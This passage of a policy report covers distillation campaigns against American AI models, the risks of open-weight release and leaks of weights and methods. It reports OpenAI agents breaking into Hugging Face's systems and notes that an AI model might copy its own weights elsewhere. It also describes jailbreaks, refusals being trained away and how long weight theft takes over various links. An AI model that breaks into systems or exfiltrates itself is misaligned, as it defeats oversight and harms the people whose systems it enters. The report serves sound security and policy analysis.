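According to Tom's Hardware, independent researchers showed in early July that attacks of this general kind worked against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could not repeat them after the companies responded. These findings confirm that the traces could be obtained, but they don't show who obtained them.

### What the counts measure

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns in its February disclosure with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours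 of that model's release. Errors in such specific claims would embarrass Anthropic, but it did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions or the counts. The division between companies is also in question because, according to the September report, some of Alibaba's accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too.

Not every exchange becomes a training example. Z.ai sent Claude more than 3 million requests in ten days, mostly to clean up material it had already distilled. Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges it relayed. Several companies had Claude grade other models' answers. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems and research new model designs, and MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for ordinary software development. Such work helps a competitor catch up, but it is more like hiring a good engineer than distilling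 a model, and anti-distillation measures might not detect it.

The counts could also be far too low. They cover only the campaigns that one provider detected against its own models, mostly over a few weeks or months, and leave out logs bought from resellers. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate that the leading American companies monitor and prevent misuse of all kinds "with mixed success". No other company has published comparable counts, although Mahmood told a House committee in April that Google and xAI had also made accusations.

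If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens of usable text, the total would be 151 billion tokens. That is about 1% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, but more than 20 times the 7 billion tokens in the cost example based on DeepSeek's own distilled models. The true length of the exchanges is unknown, and Alibaba surely discarded some. Still, a collection of that size is too small to replace pre-training but easily large enough to shape post-training.

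Anthropic makes a similar claim from its own research. It says that fewer exchanges than these campaigns harvested can produce significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use. It also says that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, a provider could not protect a dangerous capability just by blocking questions about it. But Anthropic gives no figures or methods for these experiments. In the published experiment with Qwen3-4B, a large gain in competition mathematics barely carried over to other subjects, which suggests that such spillovers are not automatic.

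### The teacher models in the advisory

The advisory is the most detailed government account of which models the Chinese companies copied. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". However, most of those twelve did not exist yet when DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025.

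| Period | American models on the list, by release date | DeepSeek releases |
|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3, R1 |
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4 | Updated V3 (March), updated R1 (May) |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.1 (August), V3.2-Exp (September) |

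The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match the name of any OpenAI product. They probably refer to versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Of the mini and nano versions, only GPT-4o mini came out before R1.

The claim makes sense if "R1 and V3" means all the models released under those names, which DeepSeek kept updating through 2025. In that case, the agencies may well have evidence that DeepSeek collected Claude and Gemini outputs for the later versions. But the list cannot support the claim that Claude, Gemini or Grok taught the original R1, which caused the alarm in January 2025. The only models on the list that could have taught it are older OpenAI models, which did not produce the long reasoning traces that R1 is known for. OpenAI's o1 did reason at length and was available in time, but it is not on the list. Even if the names include later versions, some dates still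 do not fit, because Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

The list for Moonshot has smaller oddities. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so distilling it would not obviously breach anything. It also counts one Google model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and by its nickname, "Nano Banana". These oddities suggest that the agencies compiled the lists without checking each entry against the accusation, but they do not disprove that the campaigns happened.

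The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The figure is incomplete, since DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments. But buying the data would probably have added little, because 800,000 long responses would cost $176,000 at the price assumed in the earlier cost example, about 3% of $5.6 million. The larger omission is the cost of developing the teacher model, which the model's owner paid.

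The agencies say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, which is possible but would have been tight. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That left only about five weeks, enough for some post-training but not for building a new model. Anthropic's own report doesn't confirm the claim. It says Moonshot's relayed requests went mostly to Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up.

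The surge of requests that OpenAI reported came more than a week after K3's release, so it cannot have contributed to the model as first published. Activity earlier in July was light. That month, Moonshot denied that K3 was a product of distillation.

### Did distillation close the gap?

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. The NSA, CISA and FBI side with the official, calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work, but their evidence is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which shows how much effort the companies put in but not how much they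 gained. The agencies report no test comparing a model trained with the distilled data to one trained without it.

Kratsios made a more modest claim in the White House's April memo. According to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, he warned that distillation could yield products that appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If these products are less capable than they appear, some of the catching up attributed to distillation has not happened.

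The timing fits poorly with the official's view. SCSP uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from results on more than 50 benchmarks. By SCSP's approximate readings, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before February 2025, while the earliest campaign that the agencies identify began in late 2024. The gap then grew again during 2025, when, according to the agencies, several companies were distilling American models at once.

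Distillation may still explain some of the catching up. Chinese developers may have done a lot of it undetected in 2023 and 2024, and without the campaigns of 2025 the gap might have grown to more than 9 points. SCSP itself concludes that "convergence does not establish causation", because no one can tell from benchmark scores how much of a company's progress was its own and how much was copied. It is also impossible to observe how large the gap would have been without copying.

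Controlled experiments give limited evidence of how much distillation helps. The usual evidence that it is powerful is DeepSeek's test with Qwen 32B, in which imitating R1 beat reinforcement learning by a wide margin. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares this test with a similar one by the French company Mistral. Averaged across several benchmarks, DeepSeek's distilled model scored 71.55 and the one trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 58.45, a gap of about 13 points. For Mistral's 24-billion-weight model, the scores were 60.71 and 58.91, a gap of less than 2 points. In both tests, the company used its own teacher model and a fairly small student. A follower with a good reinforcement learning programme may gain much less from distillation than the DeepSeek result implies.

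Z.ai's progress came from both American models and its own work. Anthropic has warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos in hacking, Ruberry reports. Mythos is not available to the general public, and Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil it, so GLM-5.3 seems to have got close to Mythos without learning from it directly. Z.ai's researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice challenges, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results. Z.ai's own contributions were the challenges and a base model able to learn from the solutions.

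ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the closest thing to a comparison case. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, notes that several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distillation have since overtaken it. If this account is right, ByteDance fell behind poorer companies that did distil, as one would expect if distillation mattered a lot.

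ByteDance is just one company, though, and only The Information has reported the ban. ByteDance may have fallen behind for other reasons, such as its choice of products or researchers. Stan's article also emphasises its claim that ByteDance was the only major Chinese developer Anthropic had not accused, but by then Anthropic had named only four companies and had not yet accused Z.ai or Xiaomi either.

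The best evidence that distillation matters may be how the accused companies behaved. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and the company rebuilt its access after a ban. Companies are unlikely to take that much trouble and legal risk for a marginal benefit. Anthropic's claim that the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models fits this evidence better than the official's "main reason". The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, which developers mostly teach in post-training, so distillation probably saved the most time there. The companies still had to build the base models through their own pre-training and engineering.

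Almost everyone who has taken a position has a stake in the answer. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argues that rapid Chinese progress seems to undermine the case for them only because people cannot see the distillation behind it. Chinese companies that admit to unauthorised distillation could face sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July. Nvidia, which sells the chips, published a letter on 24 July urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate development methods with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it.

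### The Chinese reply

At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. Chinese state media have been blunter. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" to slow China down. Tian is a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

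The officials are right that the technique is common. According to Caixin Global, Meta said it had used distillation throughout the training of Muse Glimmer, the open-weight model it released in August. But the American complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms, which Tian's argument does not cover.

China also counters that American companies distil Chinese models. That would be easy, since many of the best Chinese models have open weights, but much of it would be authorised. DeepSeek, for example, published R1 under a licence that lets anyone distil it. To match the American accusation, China would need to show that an American company had evaded a restriction.

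The charge of hypocrisy has more force. American developers trained their models on enormous numbers of books, articles and websites, usually without asking the people who wrote them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company with that history is poorly placed to complain when others train on its text without permission, but the history doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place or how much they helped.

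Chinese developers seem unsure where the limits are. Some have recently asked China's industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output, according to one person familiar with the discussions.

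## What changes when a model's weights are published?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the downloaded copies, fix flaws in those copies, block people who misuse them or withdraw them. It keeps these powers only over its own hosted service.

### Why release is irreversible

If researchers find a prompt that defeats a closed model's safeguards, the developer can change the model or its filters, and every user gets the change at once. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it, and those who want to exploit the flaw are the least likely to do so.

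The developer also has to decide whether to publish the weights before it knows everything the model can do. People keep finding ways to make a model more capable after its release, by connecting it to better tools, giving it more time on each task or training it further. A risk assessment that was right on release day may therefore be wrong a year later, and the developer can respond only if it has kept the weights private.

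A single skilled person can train away a model's refusals and publish the altered copy, which everyone else can then download.

Some developers announce a model days or weeks before publishing its weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In August Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, after which Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, which puts almost no conditions on use. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no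 date for ending this requirement. A two-week delay gives defenders time to prepare and evaluators a last chance to raise an alarm, but it does not help against misuse discovered after the weights are released.

### Who can run the file

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all its weights in fast memory. The memory needed is roughly

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

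where the parameters are, for practical purposes, the weights. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each. Rounding them to 4 bits, or half a byte, makes the model a quarter of the size and usually slightly less accurate. The table applies the formula to a small model, to Beam, which the American company Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and to Kimi K3.

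| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Beam | 501 billion | 1,003 GB | 251 GB | One top data-centre chip, with little to spare |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | A server with eight such chips |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's documentation page, confirms the figure of 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, which saves computation but not memory, since the next token may need different ones. Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power, measured the file at 1,561 GB, which is larger than the formula gives. The difference arises because some of the weights are still 16-bit numbers and the 4-bit format stores an extra scaling number for every 32 weights.

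vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of popular software for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. At the 288 GB per chip that vLLM (2026) gives elsewhere, they hold 2,304 GB, enough for the weights and the text that the model is working on. Nvidia's previous chip, the B200, has at most 192 GB, so eight of them fall about 25 GB short, and vLLM sets the minimum at sixteen.

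Almost anyone can run a small model, while K3 needs a machine that few individuals own. But Hyperstack ran K3 on rented hardware for $64 an hour, so an afternoon costs a few hundred dollars. Limited hardware also limits how capable a model someone can run. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores ten points below the best model of any kind on a general index of ability, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below.

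Most users don't need to rent a server either, because hosting firms do it for them. CoreWeave and Google Cloud support K3 on their machines, and NVIDIA offers a standalone trial service. In *Kimi K3 from day zero*, Umans AI, a small host, says it serves the model "without a partner deal", meaning it never had to ask Moonshot for special terms. Customers send requests through an API, just as they would to a closed model. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 open-weight models were eight of the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

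A host can identify its customers, monitor them and turn them away, so hosting restores some of the control that publication removed. But each host decides how to use that control. NVIDIA, for example, makes users responsible for adding guardrails. A customer banned by one host can switch to another, or rent a server and run the model there.

### When a copied capability becomes public

Open-weight release can spread capabilities gained through unauthorised distillation. A company trains a student model on a closed model's outputs, against the provider's terms, and then publishes the student's weights. Although only that company broke the terms, anyone can then use the capabilities it gained, and the provider can't stop them by closing their accounts.

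GLM-5.3 is one of the better-documented cases of AI capabilities spreading. According to Anthropic, Z.ai used American models to help train it in hacking, though only part of its ability came from them, and then published the weights.

The evidence that the earlier GLM-5.2 was distilled is much weaker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond, and similar test scores can't establish whether the model was distilled.

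Safeguards on a closed model may limit what a model distilled from it can learn. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests in its headline that distillation may explain why K3 is comparatively weak at hacking. One plausible reason is that American providers block many hacking requests, which leaves the distilled model few examples to learn from. Anthropic, however, claims that distilled models can gain dangerous skills even from exchanges that contain little about them. No published test has settled which view is correct.

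Once a student model's weights are published, further copying becomes easier. Anyone who has the weights can read the model's full output probabilities, which closed providers hide, and train another model on them. This kind of distillation is more informative than training on text alone, and no provider is monitoring it. People with the weights can also make the model smaller. R1 needs a large server, while the smallest student DeepSeek distilled from it is much weaker but takes up less than 1 GB at 4 bits per weight.

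Hedlin proposes that closed-model companies sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers. Licensed distillation would not breach the companies' terms, but the capability would still end up in published weights that nobody can take back.

### What evaluators found

The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

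The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got more mixed results. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without extra filters. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved developing an attack on a known flaw in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, without an openly malicious framing. GLM-5.2 never refused these, even over hundreds of messages.

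These results are compatible if the refusals depend mainly on the user's stated purpose, which a real attacker can leave out. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones. However, none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack it through instructions hidden in emails or documents.

CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights, so its findings could not have affected the release. By contrast, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint study by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, appeared four days before K3's weights. It tested K3 on 41 exploit-development tasks based on V8 flaws and on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

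| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-development score | 24% | 32% | 57% (Claude Mythos Preview, in CAISI's earlier assessment) |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not stated | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

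K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators switched off the outer safeguards of the American models to measure their full ability, so the last column shows more ability than the public could get from those models.

The one-in-ten success rate is a rough estimate, but it matters more when anyone can run the model, because an attacker can keep retrying. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 give a 90% chance. A closed provider might notice someone repeatedly attacking the same network. An attacker with a downloaded model is limited only by computing power and the risk that the victim notices. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real networks would be harder to attack.

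Other tests also found limits. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a set that required long chains of steps. It often got through the early stages but then failed to build on them. Irregular rates its overall hacking ability close to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but with lower reliability. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's best model trailed American models most in software engineering and hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* now estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking.

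All these tests measured the open-weight models as their developers released them, so CAISI's safeguard results show only how easy GLM-5.2 is to misuse by prompting. OpenAI tried to find the worst case before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe how they acted as a capable attacker and used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it with web browsing on tasks related to creating a threat, and for hacking, they trained it on security puzzles that involve breaking into a prepared system.

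The resulting model was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than existing open-weight models. OpenAI used the results in deciding to release gpt-oss. The company had an interest in that outcome, but it also had the skill and hardware for a serious test, which most outside evaluators lack. The test covered a 2025 model and 2025 methods, so it is weak evidence about a model like K3.

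### Can protection be part of the weights?

Open-weight developers can still train their models to refuse. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Such training protects against casual misuse and helps companies that want a well-behaved model. Developers also offer separate safety models, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, which screens text and images against written rules. But these safety models work only if the person running the main model leaves them on.

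A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about subjects that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier protections could withstand. Filtering did not harm performance on unrelated subjects.

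This is the most encouraging result so far for open-weight safety, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. The test also used little compute. By the rule of thumb in the earlier cost example, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about nine chip-hours, so a well-funded group could train on far more text if it could collect it. K3 is about 400 times as large as the models in the study, and larger models may be better at working out what the filter removed.

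Filtering is less promising against hacking, which is the capability that evaluators have documented most clearly in open-weight models. Much of what makes biological weapons possible is specific knowledge, which a filter can look for. Finding a flaw in software takes the same skill as fixing it, so removing that skill would ruin the model's ability to program. Models can also learn hacking through practice after pre-training, as GLM-5.3 did when Z.ai trained it on its own challenges, and filtering the pre-training text doesn't prevent this.

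### The case for release

Open weights make independent checks more reliable, because an evaluator who runs the published weights, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, knows which model is answering. *Deep Ignorance* also depended on full access, because its researchers had to control the training data and then retrain the weights.

Privacy matters especially in security work. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that security teams handle code, logs and vulnerability reports that they can't easily send outside their systems. A local model lets them use AI on this material, but they must then handle monitoring and access control themselves.

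Published weights have also helped defenders. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since a technology company with its own AI engineers can start using a new model for defense far sooner than a hospital can.

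Open weights also put downward pressure on prices and make users less dependent on any one company. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, calculates that the best open-weight model scores three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price. It cites farmers in East Africa who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants, even without a phone signal. Small models of this kind add little to catastrophic risk, so a rule that treated all open weights alike would sacrifice their benefits while barely reducing that risk.

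### Marginal risk and the growing total

Whether a release is too dangerous depends on what it is compared with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what already exists. An assessor identifies a specific threat, then works out how large the risk is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The assessor then looks for evidence of how much open models add, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of these steps. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to establish the marginal risk in many areas.

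The test guards against blaming a model for information that anyone could find in a library, but its result depends on the baseline. K3 scored 8 percentage points higher on exploit development than GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. It added no new hacking ability beyond that of the best closed models, but it made an existing level of ability available without monitoring. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both closed and open models. Reflection compared Beam with existing open models and judged that the model would have a limited effect on four kinds of severe risk.

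Critics reply that successive releases can each pass this test while the total risk grows. Suppose developers agree to publish a model only if it scores no more than 10 points above the best existing open-weight model on exploit development. K3 passes because it scores 32% and the best existing model scores 24%. After three more releases with gains of the same size, all within the rule, open-weight models would score 56%, about the same as the restricted Mythos Preview. The baseline can only rise, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

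Developers could prevent this by agreeing not to publish any model above a fixed level of hacking ability, whatever others had already released. But one developer can't enforce such a limit on the rest. If a rival has published an equally capable model, withholding another one reduces the risk very little, so the marginal comparison is a fair guide for that developer's decision. The total risk matters more for a government or a group of developers that can influence the whole series of releases.

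## How do weights, methods and other secrets leak from AI developers?

An employee, a business partner or a hacker may copy weights that a developer keeps private, and the developer cannot take back the copy, just as it cannot take back weights it has published. Developers also lose training methods and source code. Stolen weights give the recipient a working model at once, whereas a stolen method helps only someone who can train models. Researchers have also worked out some of a closed model's weights from the output of its API, but so far only a small part of any large model's weights.

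### Weight leaks so far

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people using a torrent download pieces of the files from one another, so there was no central server to shut down.

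The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and took up about 130 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Soon after the leak, a programmer released software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. In July 2023, about four months after the leak, Meta let anyone download its next model, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and users noticed that it answered much like one of Mistral's closed models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said the leaked file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2. A watermark can help a developer recognise its model and perhaps trace the leak, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the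 file. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, and did not demand the file's removal.

Both developers had given the weights to outsiders before the leak. The leading closed-model companies share theirs with far fewer people, although they run models in cloud companies' data centres.

No one appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights. Google said in February 2026 that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled, patient hackers who often work for governments. In September it described criminals who stole less advanced models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026), they took companies' own models, prompts, source code and research between April and June, then threatened to publish them unless the victims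 paid. One victim was a healthcare organisation that lost a model it had trained itself, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese account of the same findings.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft. A government that had the weights would want to use them quietly, and a developer that discovered the theft might prefer not to announce it.

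### How long it takes to copy a model

Closed-model companies rarely disclose how large their models are, but a terabyte (1,000 GB) is a reasonable round estimate, since Kimi K3's file is about 1.5 terabytes. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and dividing that by the connection speed gives the copying time.

| Connection | Bits per second | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre connection | 10 billion | 13 minutes |
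| Fast office connection | 1 billion | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Good home connection | 100 million | 22 hours |
| Connection with a strict limit | 1 million | 93 days |

Security researchers propose limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, because a thief who needs three months is much more likely to get caught than one who needs an afternoon. The same limit would slow down a model that tried to copy its own weights elsewhere. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits as part of stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.

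These limits are practical because text is much smaller than weights. Suppose one group of chips holds a copy of the model and writes 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token. It sends out 40 kilobytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte would take 289 days. The developer can therefore set a strict limit without affecting customers. But the limit has to apply to each group of chips separately. If a provider runs 1,000 such groups, a thief who could use all their outgoing capacity at once would need only seven hours.

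Thieves can also shrink the file by rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits, which would cut the 93 days to 23. Developers need fast connections to move weights between their own data centres, and those connections are an obvious target for attackers. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building.

### Stolen methods and code

Training methods are harder to protect because they do not exist in a single file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, examines "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. The same insight may exist in source code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who developed it. An insight that takes a few sentences to explain can be as valuable as one that takes tens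 of thousands of lines of code to implement. Experts who took part in the study said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to almost all of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports the prosecutors' account that he moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account over about a year. The files were about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied material into a note-taking application on his work laptop and uploaded the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. He also had an intern use his badge so he seemed to be at the office while he was in China.

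Ding founded a Shanghai company, Zhisuan, while still working at Google. One of the company's documents mentioned Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". His lawyers argued that the files were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors had not shown he meant to use them to benefit his company or China, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

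In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence was too weak to show that Ding intended or knew this during the period covered by the charges. The trade secret convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

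Ding is appealing his conviction, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes, and the Justice Department is appealing the judge's decision on espionage. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies on 19 October. One of the four is MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that the department says funded Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry says the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen secrets.

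The convictions establish that Ding took Google's secrets, but not that anyone used them to train a leading model. His case is therefore much better evidence of how insiders take secrets than of how much stolen methods help developers catch up.

Hackers also look for AI research outside the main AI companies. A group that Google links to China stole data from American and Canadian universities, medical institutions and military research centres for more than a year before anyone detected it, according to iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities*. The group searched for several subjects, including AI, defence intelligence and medical research.

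American developers accuse each other too. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, accusing the company of hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but let xAI submit a new one. A developer that sues a rival must show what the rival did with the files, even if an engineer did take them.

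### Secrets that leave without a thief

Mistakes can expose code as well. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, by including a debugging file in a routine update. Copies spread online within hours. The code did not include Claude's weights, but it showed how Anthropic instructs the model, gives it tools and manages its work on long tasks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such supporting software as an algorithmic insight because it can improve a model's performance without retraining. Competitors could apply what they learned from the code to their own models, though they could already study much of the tool's behaviour by using it.

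Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, even if they take no files. A researcher who knows which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, where the law makes it very hard for a company to stop former staff from joining a competitor. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new AI laboratory, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. Trade secret law forbids passing on specific secrets, but these are difficult to separate from a person's general skill.

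Developers also publish methods deliberately. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design built on attention, in 2017. The same year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training favours the kind they prefer. DeepSeek described R1's training in detail in January 2025. These publications are not leaks, but they may well have spread more know-how than any known theft. They also make it harder to tell how much a theft helped a competitor, because the competitor may have learned the same thing from a paper.

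Developers sometimes reveal a secret by releasing a product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reproduce. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning traces but announced that it had used reinforcement learning and that performance improved with longer reasoning. Competitors then knew that the approach worked and was worth funding. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, although it may have started similar work before OpenAI's announcement.

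### What a method is worth without chips

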